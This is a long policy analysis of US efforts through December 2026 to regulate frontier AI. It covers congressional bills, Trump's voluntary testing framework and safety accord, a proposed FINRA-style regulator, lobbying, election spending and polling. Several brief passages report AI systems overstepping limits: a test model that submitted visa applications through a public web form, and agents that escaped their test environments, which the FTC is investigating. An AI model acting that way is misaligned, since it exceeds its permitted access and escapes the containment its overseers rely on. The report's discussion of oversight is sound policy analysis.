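These rules would force Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta to break up or leave much of the AI business. Supporters could welcome that as a check on concentrated power, but limiting corporate power is a different goal from preventing a catastrophe, and the breakups would give the plan many more opponents. Jayapal's outline also does not define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a bank that trains its own models would need a charter.

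Asking Congress to approve individual companies is the weakest part of the plan. Jayapal's model is national banks, which get their charters from a specialised agency. In the nineteenth century, American legislatures often granted bank charters one at a time, and complaints about favouritism and bribery helped persuade many states to adopt general rules. An AI company awaiting a vote in Congress would have a strong incentive to spend heavily on lobbying. The proposed authority could approve large companies too, and do it better than Congress.

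Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to permanently ban superintelligence, which Casar describes as AI too powerful for humans to control. Such a system is hard to identify before anyone has built it. A limit on training compute would be fairly easy to check, but it would also stop harmless models and could miss a dangerous one trained more efficiently. A ban on letting AI improve itself without people would target the danger more directly, but it would require inspectors inside the companies.

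Amodei argues that a ban or pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. This argument is weaker for systems that nobody can control, since a country gains no dependable advantage from building one. Amodei believes that companies can build advanced AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. Casar would not leave that judgement to Anthropic. Lawmakers could instead prohibit superintelligence until an independent body confirmed that people could control it, but the developer would then need a licence, and somebody would have to devise a test of control that both sides trusted.

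## June to December 2026: the White House's voluntary route

While members of Congress drafted these bills, the Trump administration relied on agreements with the companies. In the summer of 2026 it set up a voluntary scheme for testing new models, and in September it persuaded six companies to sign a one-page safety accord. It also considered letting the industry regulate itself under the SEC's supervision.

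### The June order

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on June 2. He had scaled back an earlier version, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*.

The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The NSA's director would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

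Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A developer could ask whether its model was covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government would choose together. An electricity company, for example, might get the model early and use it to find flaws in its own software before criminals had a model as capable.

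The 30 days are a maximum, so a company could offer two days and still participate. It would not have to change the model if officials found a problem. Because the test measures cyber skills, a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking might never count as covered.

Trump's order does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Biden's 2023 order required companies to report on their models but did not give officials access to those models. Trump's order allows officials that access, but only if the company agrees.

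### An unpublished framework

On August 4, officials presented the finished framework at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The companies agreed to the framework, but the administration does not plan to publish it, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

Public knowledge of the framework comes from leaks. It reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present a national security risk, though one of Nolan's sources said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies should submit models that are nearly ready for release. Officials from several agencies would examine each model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it.

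Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan takes this to include the developer's own staff. If she is right, the framework would restrict internal use of an untested model, which most American proposals would not do. It would also give companies a reason not to volunteer, since their engineers could lose access to their best model for a month.

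Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, which is a serious gap because nobody can recall them after release. Some of the models that worry Washington most are open-weight models from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which would be unlikely to volunteer even if the framework covered them.

It is hard to judge what the reviews have achieved because officials may keep the benchmarking classified and share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The public therefore has no assured way to learn which models officials have examined or what they found. Government pressure had affected several models before the framework existed. Eastland and Cook report in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. The export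 controls that made Anthropic disable Fable 5 led it to disable Mythos 5 as well. Both companies called the government's actions excessive. A developer deciding whether to volunteer for review would know that officials could also use other means, such as export controls, to get what they wanted.

Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". ARI, which wants stricter rules than Thierer does, also objected to the secrecy, arguing that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work if only technology companies can read it. The government has good reason to hide the questions in a hacking test, since developers could train their models to pass it, but much less reason to hide which kinds of model the framework covers or how a review works.

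### The accord's four layers

Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the title does not limit the accord to AI well beyond human ability.

The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, although both companies had joined the White House commitments of 2023. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company promised:

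- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and stop it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes what they reveal.

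The 2023 commitments had included outside red-teaming but not an auditor or a board committee. The board committee may be useful because directors who receive a warning cannot later claim they weren't told. In 2021 Boeing's directors agreed to a $237.5 million settlement with shareholders who had accused them of neglecting safety before two 737 MAX crashes.

The accord has no safety standard. The auditor would assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are meant to do. If a company designed a filter to catch half of all dangerous requests, an auditor who found that it caught half would have to conclude that it was operating as intended.

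Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also names no common auditor and no single testing method. A company could therefore hire a firm that has never examined a frontier model, and few firms have. The auditor's report goes to the company's board, and the accord does not commit the company to publishing it or sending it to the government.

The accord also has no stated penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord might still have some indirect legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a broken public promise as deception, as it has in privacy cases. But the FTC would struggle to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", the word the accord uses.

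The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) warns that this could raise antitrust problems, since competitors would be agreeing on how to run their businesses. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

### The dates set in December

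On December 3 officials met the signatories and announced a timetable, which the Singapore broadcaster CNA reported:

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and "aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

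These dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask on January 1 whether a company has hired an auditor. They also bring outside audits forward by at least a year, because Illinois does not require them until 2028.

But the companies would choose auditors a month before they had to settle the minimum standards. An experienced auditor could use that month to tell a company that its draft standards were too vague to audit. The auditor would then be judging standards it had helped write, so the company should ask someone else to review the standards. The companies also had only four weeks to find auditors, so unless they had already started looking, they would probably hire organisations they knew well.

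### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and federal personnel director Scott Kupor. Hindustan Times also lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members. Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice are outside advisers.

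The Force has no statutory authority or budget, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Its members can use the powers of the agencies they run, but the Force itself cannot fine a company or demand documents.

The Force has 120 days to report to Trump on AI risks, standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the dangers of regulating too much. The report should arrive in February 2027, soon after the accord's last deadline. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, can extend the Force's term or move its work to another agency, according to a leaked charter described in N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*.

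The charter also proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round safeguards. A law would need to define such attempts carefully, because users try to get round chatbots' safeguards all the time.

The Force has meanwhile tried to get the reports without a law. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning to AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, the Force called reporting and fixing incidents a national security duty and not a voluntary step, but did not specify how it would check compliance or punish companies that did not report. The Force is considering creating a legal duty to report these incidents, which implies that companies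 do not already have one covering all of them.

The government has received some reports anyway. A State Department official said Anthropic had told the department about a test model that submitted one visa application through a public web form in May and 19 more in August. The department processed none of the applications. Officials have no comparable way to learn about an incident that a company doesn't report.

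Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that the Force lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress. She had earlier argued that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency, where the public can question it, rather than in the national security apparatus. Her party is divided on this point, since the bill from fellow Democrat Josh Gottheimer would have the NSA conduct the reviews.

### A FINRA for AI

Eastland and Cook reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the securities industry's self-regulatory body. The regulator would report to the SEC, and AI companies and Wall Street would help set its standards. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a broadly similar plan, which Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised.

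In October, Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton might still let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation. Clayton knows this model well as a former chairman of the SEC.

FINRA has power over brokers mainly because federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join it. A broker that FINRA expels usually has to leave the business. The accord has nothing similar:

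| | FINRA | The accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | More than 3,000 firms, nearly all because the law requires it | Six companies that chose to sign |
| Who sets the rules | FINRA, normally with the SEC's approval | The companies, at regular meetings |
| Who checks | FINRA's own examiners | An auditor each company hires |
| Punishment | Fines, suspension or expulsion | None stated |
| Who supervises | The SEC | No agency with legal authority over it |

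FINRA also collects its own evidence, so it does not have to rely on brokers to report their own misconduct. IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI* describes how FINRA searches enormous volumes of data for signs of fraud. An AI regulator would need something similar, such as direct access to the logs of AI agents' activity.

Congress could give an AI body most of these powers, but the body would lack the conditions that make FINRA work. When FINRA expels one broker out of thousands, the customers move to another. Shutting one of six frontier developers out of the market would disrupt a large part of the economy, so the companies might doubt that the body would ever do it. A handful of members could also dominate the rule-writing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that design choices like these would decide whether such a body worked.

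The Constitution limits how much power Congress can hand to a private body. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) introduces a paper on this question by Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas. Frazier thinks the government's existing systems are unsuited to detecting the risks of advanced AI. In a 2024 case about this constitutional limit, a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body that could block a model would probably also need a public agency to review its decisions.

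Finance also has an example of supervision that firms could leave whenever they liked. From 2004 the SEC supervised five large investment banks under a voluntary programme. By the end of September 2008 Lehman Brothers had gone bankrupt, Bear Stearns had sold itself in a rescue and Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale. The SEC's chairman closed the programme that month, saying that voluntary regulation did not work. This experience supports Steele's (2026) argument, in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Banks under mandatory supervision failed too, so a legal duty would not have been enough by itself.

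### The FTC and the "moat"

Stan reports that Ferguson's FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over agents that escaped their test environments. METR is the non-profit that examined the Hugging Face attack. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) adds that the FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive practices and will probably compel executives to testify and companies to produce documents. Unlike the Force, the FTC can take a company to court.

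The investigation could produce evidence that the accord lets companies withhold. But it puts Ferguson in an awkward position, because he also helps lead the Force, which wants the same companies to report their mistakes promptly. A company's lawyers may advise it to disclose as little as possible while his agency is looking for a violation. Investigating METR might also make other outside evaluators more reluctant to examine incidents.

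Like the critics of licensing in 2023, Ferguson has warned that companies may use safety concerns to win regulations that act as a "moat" against competitors. The warning applies to the administration's August framework at least as well as to the main bills, which put their heaviest duties on the largest developers. The framework is secret, and only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed it. Smaller and open-source developers told Nolan they feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved".

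### The case for self-policing

Trump says the companies "understand that they have to self-police". Kupor made a more careful argument in an October interview, reported in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He wants developers to test their products and outside auditors to report to the developers' boards, while the government can still verify compliance and enforce existing laws, such as product liability law. He added that if the United States slowed down, its adversaries would carry on. Sacks had made a similar point in July about Moonshot's Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, saying that America was "tying itself in knots" over government approval.

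The best argument for this approach is speed. The companies promised to hire auditors within about three months of signing the accord, while the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, was still a bill in December. They can also change their standards quickly as they learn what works, which is harder with a statute.

The China argument is a weak reason to prefer the voluntary route, because a legal duty to hire an auditor would not delay a model any longer than a promise to hire one.

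Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told AP that the consequences of hacking incidents would grow as models improved, and questioned whether companies' intentions matched the public interest. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. The companies backed away from their promises to pause, which supports both critics' arguments.

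Kupor said the government would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". Officials would need a legal right to see the auditors' reports and the models themselves to check that work routinely, but neither the June order nor the accord gives them one. The accord says it may make sense "over time" to turn its four layers into law, and that right would be a good place to start.

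## Lobbying, public opinion and votes up to December 2026

Only Congress could give officials that right, and AI companies now spend far more on influencing Congress than they did in 2023. Some of the money pays lobbyists to talk to lawmakers and officials, and companies must report this spending every quarter. Companies and their executives also give to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates or coordinate with them.

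### Federal lobbying

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $0.26 million | $1.76 million | $2.99 million | $3.75 million |
| Anthropic | $0.28 million | $0.72 million | $3.1 million | $5.64 million |

OpenAI's figures up to 2025 are sums of the quarterly reports collected by Ithildin, an unofficial compilation. Anthropic's first two figures are from OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, although Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* puts the first at $210,000. Anthropic's 2025 total is from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The 2026 totals are the figures for the first half of the year plus the third-quarter figures in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

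The larger technology companies still spend more. Meta spent about $19 million on lobbying in 2023. Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025* puts its 2025 spending at $26.29 million. Raw Story reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.62 million in 2025 and Microsoft spent $10.1 million. But these companies also lobby on privacy, competition and children's safety, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the money went to lobbying on AI.

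Published lobbying totals for the same company often differ. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* cites a Financial Times figure of $1.8 million for OpenAI's spending in the first half of 2025, while OpenAI's own reports add up to $1.18 million. The higher figure probably adds the fees that outside lobbying firms reported, which would count them twice because a company's own report should already include them.

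The filings also reveal little about what a company wants. Anthropic (2026) listed "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards" among its topics for the first quarter, along with export controls, energy and military procurement. It named bills on chip exports and children's safety but none on frontier safety. OpenAI's *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 listed only AI, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and copyright. By the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI was also lobbying on safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

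Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that listing a topic in a lobbying filing does not show whether the company supported or opposed a measure. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, claims that OpenAI spent $1.02 million in early 2026 to hinder regulation. The amount matches the filings, but the purpose is the group's interpretation.

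Many others lobby on AI too. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI at least once in 2025, or 26% of the total, up from 11% in 2022. This overstates how many lobbyists work for the AI industry, because one meeting is enough to count and not all the clients are AI companies. Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) reported that sports leagues, record labels and AARP, which represents older Americans, had all listed AI in their filings by late 2023.

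Some of the most effective lobbying costs little. Lau and colleagues describe how Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, built a close relationship with President Trump and lobbied for months to sell advanced chips to China. In December 2025, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Nvidia reported spending less on lobbying that year than Meta did in a typical quarter, so spending is a poor measure of access to the president.

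### How companies influence policy

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve itself at the public's expense. The experts mainly worried that companies' influence would lead to no rules, weak rules, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily over others.

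| Channel of influence | Experts who identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information that policymakers receive | 9 |
| Prestige, which makes officials defer to industry figures | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Lobbying filings cover only part of the second row. A company that persuades officials to think of AI mainly as a race with China may not need to lobby against a particular audit rule. The third and fourth rows matter especially in frontier AI because outsiders depend on developers for access to models and incident records. Wei and his co-authors recommended more technical expertise in government, independent funding for research, and stronger transparency and ethics rules.

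The interviews record what 17 experts believed, and a channel of influence that many of them mention may not change many laws. To show that it does, a researcher would need to trace particular requests into the text of particular bills, as one can partly do with Anthropic's letter on SB 1047. Even then, legislators may have made the same change for their own reasons.

### What OpenAI asked for in public and in private

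In May 2023 Altman asked senators to create a licensing agency. A month later, Time magazine published documents on OpenAI's lobbying in Europe, obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. In a paper sent to officials in September 2022, OpenAI had argued that GPT-3, one of its models, was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. OpenAI also objected to an amendment that could have put systems such as ChatGPT's predecessors in the AI Act's high-risk category. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not put them in that category.

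OpenAI wrote its paper eight months before Altman's testimony, and the licence he proposed would also have exempted the products OpenAI was then selling, which makes the contrast less damning. The company was fairly consistent in wanting strict rules for future models and light ones for its own current models. But a senator who heard only the testimony would have learned that OpenAI wanted the strict rules, and not how hard it was working for the light ones. The documents do not prove that OpenAI changed the law, since other companies wanted much the same thing.

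In 2026, OpenAI backed Illinois's annual audit and called for mandatory national rules, while its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund the largest campaign against a legislator who had written a frontier AI law. Brockman gave his own money, so the donations are not evidence of OpenAI's policy, but politicians who receive such money or fear it will be spent against them may not make that distinction.

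### The money in the 2026 elections

Brockman's donations went to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025 that wants one national approach to AI regulation. A rival network, Public First, wants more government oversight. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded it. Carson also headed ARI.

| Network | Main donors | Money |
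|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Greg and Anna Brockman; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Over $125 million raised in 2025 |
| Public First | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei | $80 million raised, half of it from Anthropic |
| Meta's committees | Meta | $65 million announced, for state elections |

The first total comes from Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* and the second from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that Meta planned to put $20 million into a California committee and $45 million into its American Technology Excellence Project, though it may have spent less.

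Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) says AI companies and a few major donors gave over $180 million before the midterms to elect candidates who would advance their preferred policies. That is accurate, but the donors don't all prefer the same policies. The total includes money from Anthropic, which wants stricter federal rules than Leading the Future does. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action told Infobae that all the money is on the side of no regulation. Public First's $80 million shows that he is wrong, although the side that favors regulation does have less money.

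*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic made its gifts on the condition that the money not be spent on elections. This condition limits less than it seems to, because a group that receives millions for its other work can put more of its remaining money into campaigns.

Voters often could not tell that an advertisement came from people with an interest in AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, and another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". According to *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

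### What happened in the targeted races

Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Sledge found that the two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, out of $50.7 million on all primaries. Scripps News reports that Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, spent over $8 million of that $21.3 million against him. According to Common Dreams' *‘What Oligarchy Looks Like’*, some of the attacks were about his past work for Palantir, a data company that supplies immigration enforcement, rather than about AI.

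Bores lost in June and blamed AI "oligarchs". But if both counts cover the same spending, the groups supporting him spent about $13 million, more than Think Big did. His defeat is therefore weak evidence that industry money can end the career of anyone who regulates AI. It may still frighten other legislators, few of whom could expect $13 million in support.

The table lists some of the other races. Its figures for November come mainly from UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* and Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Guardrails Alliance is another group that wants stricter rules.

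| Race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, House (Democratic primary) | Over $1 million from Leading the Future for Melissa Bean | Bean won |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham from American Mission (Leading the Future's Republican arm) and Building the Future | Graham lost |
| North Carolina, House | Over $500,000 from American Mission for Laurie Buckhout | Won the primary, lost in November |
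| Montana, House | Over $500,000 from American Mission for Aaron Flint; over $1 million from Guardrails Alliance against him | Flint lost |
| California, House | $3 million from Public First to a committee for Scott Wiener | Wiener won |
| California, House | Over $1 million from Guardrails Alliance against Jimmy Gomez | Gomez lost |

Leading the Future did better in the primaries. Fox News reported that it spent $1.4 million in Texas on four Republicans, who all won or reached a runoff. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reported that it also backed Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's Republican author, in his California primary. This support suggests that the group can accept some federal rules if they displace state laws, as Obernolte's bill would.

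A high success rate means little when a group mostly backs favourites. Sledge calculated a few days before the vote that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future still had $34 million in cash. Sledge suggests that public anger about data centers and jobs made the networks cautious.

The November defeats are also weak evidence that AI money backfired. The three losing candidates in the table whom Leading the Future supported were all Republicans, in a very bad year for their party. The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes that voters were angry about prices and the war in Iran, and that the president's party usually loses midterm elections. The crypto industry, whose 2024 campaign Leading the Future copied, spent $64 million trying to defeat Sherrod Brown in Ohio, but he won.

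Political spending can also influence lawmakers before anyone votes. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project says Leading the Future tried to intimidate lawmakers into avoiding AI safety altogether. Filings and election results cannot show how often lawmakers held back bills for this reason, because a bill that is never introduced leaves no record. Leading the Future plans to spend again in 2028. Brockman has become more hesitant, withdrawing a further $25 million donation in September, according to a New York Times report cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation.

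### What the campaigners want

The groups that want stronger rules disagree about how strong they should be:

- AVERI wants audits for all frontier developers.
- Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants mandatory incident reports, government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, and liability rules, according to Lau and colleagues.
- Irreplaceable, a new campaign, wants all frontier AI development to halt.

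Industry employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026, two months before Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier".

Irreplaceable began a campaign in early December with a budget of at least $1 million, according to an Associated Press article carried by WPXI. Irreplaceable's executive director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a halt would give Congress time to write good laws. This sensibly answers the complaint that legislation moves too slowly, but Congress would have to pass the halt first, which would probably be harder than passing an audit rule.

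The Irreplaceable campaign is modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. The movement won referendums in eight states in November 1982, and the House passed a freeze resolution the next year. The Senate did not pass it, and no freeze followed. The movement may still have made arms control more attractive to politicians who would never have supported a freeze. Irreplaceable could similarly make mandatory audits look moderate. The freeze movement also asked both superpowers to stop together, which is easier to defend than a halt by one country.

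Supporters of safety rules have also argued about whether to trade away state laws. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* describes the dispute as of October 2025. The writers Dean Ball and Anton Leicht urged safety advocates to accept broad preemption of state laws in return for federal frontier rules, even if that meant abandoning allies who cared more about children or jobs. They expected those issues to crowd out frontier safety, and they expected industry money to weaken the advocates' position.

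Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, thought this would betray the allies that safety advocates would need in later fights. He preferred to offer preemption limited to frontier safety in exchange for transparency rules, formal authority for CAISI and perhaps a testing regime. He has the better argument after the election, because Democrats won and the industry's money proved less frightening than Ball and Leicht expected. The July text of the FRONTIER Act was an attempt at a similar bargain, but many safety groups still considered its preemption too broad.

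### What the polls measure

| Poll | Date | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | August 2024 | 5,410 US adults | 58% worried more that government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far |
| Gallup, for the Special Competitive Studies Project | April to May 2025 | 3,128 US adults | 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly |
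| Gallup | 2026 | Americans | 70% opposed AI data centers in their local area |
| AP-NORC | September 2026 | Americans | 64% thought AI had been developing "too fast" |
| NBC exit poll | November 2026 | Midterm voters | 56% called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress |

The Campaign Legal Center cites the data center poll, and Crowell & Moring give the exit poll's percentage. The exit poll question is the least useful for frontier regulation because it combines two subjects. A voter angry about electricity bills and one worried about losing control of AI would give the same answer, and so might someone who voted for a candidate because a new data center promised jobs.

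In November, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers. Crowell & Moring also report that on November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from the cost of powering data centers. No frontier safety bill has had a comparable vote. Blocking a data center may slow one company's training, but it does not require any developer to test its models or report incidents.

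The 2025 Gallup question is better evidence of support for safety rules because it mentioned a drawback, slower development. But it also mentioned data security, which many people want for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. People who gave the AP-NORC answer could have wanted a pause, a licence or just more caution from companies. Together, the polls show that most Americans want AI regulated, but hardly any voters have a view on whether an auditor should report to Commerce or how long a company should have to report an incident. Lobbyists care about those details, and can weaken a popular law by changing them without opposing the law itself.

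### The votes in the new Congress

From January, the Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, including independents who sit with them. The table shows how many Republican votes they will need if every member votes and every Democrat agrees.

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
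| Override a veto in the House | 290 | About 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |

Some AI bills look able to win four Republican votes in the Senate. Hawley has already sponsored several with Democrats, and the data center bill won many more than four Republican votes. Overriding a veto is far less likely, since Republicans would have to defy Trump openly. In practice, a frontier AI bill will need his signature or his willingness to let it become law unsigned.

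Democrats also disagree among themselves. Some want to ban superintelligence and some want audits. Others won their seats with help from Leading the Future. Its affiliate Think Big, for example, supported Jared Moskowitz of Florida, who kept his seat.

The election brought Congress several new members with strong views on AI. Wiener wants independently verified safety standards, fines for breaking them and whistleblower protection. Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, wants to ban superintelligence and self-improving AI, and to create an independent safety agency. He will have only one vote, but any senator can offer amendments and delay bills that need quick agreement.

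State elections may matter as much. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of government in six more states. They also won the attorney general's office in Texas, Ohio and three other states. More states could therefore copy Illinois's audit requirement or pass a stricter one. Companies would then value federal preemption more and have a reason to accept stronger federal rules in exchange for it.

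### Committees, preemption and a possible deal

House Democrats first have to decide who will write the bill. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI. Semafor reported in November that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against such a panel to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee on AI, but Democrats chose Chuck Schumer over him as leader on December 1, and Schumer has not said whether he supports one.

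A special committee could examine the whole subject, while existing committees tend to see only its commercial, scientific or military side. But such committees often have no power to send bills to the floor. If Congress created one without that power, members would hold more hearings, but bills would still have to go through the committees whose leaders had opposed creating it.

Preemption divides the parties more deeply. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor, according to the Washington Examiner. Trahan has since moved towards a federal floor, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. That could please Democrats but make it harder to win over four Republican senators.

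Owen Daniels of Georgetown's CSET told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the White House's March framework. They could combine frontier rules with measures the White House already supports, such as protecting children and limiting electricity prices. He warned that Democrats might struggle both to do this and to convince voters that the bill addressed all their concerns. A broader package would attract more supporters, but each new subject would bring in another committee and another group of lobbyists.

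Nat Purser, AVERI's policy director, is more hopeful. She sees "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress because the public is paying more attention and state laws are putting pressure on Washington. By early December, though, members were still exchanging drafts and had announced no agreement on preemption. Trahan's revised bill could probably pass the House with Democratic votes alone, but to become law it would still need support from Republican senators and Trump's consent.
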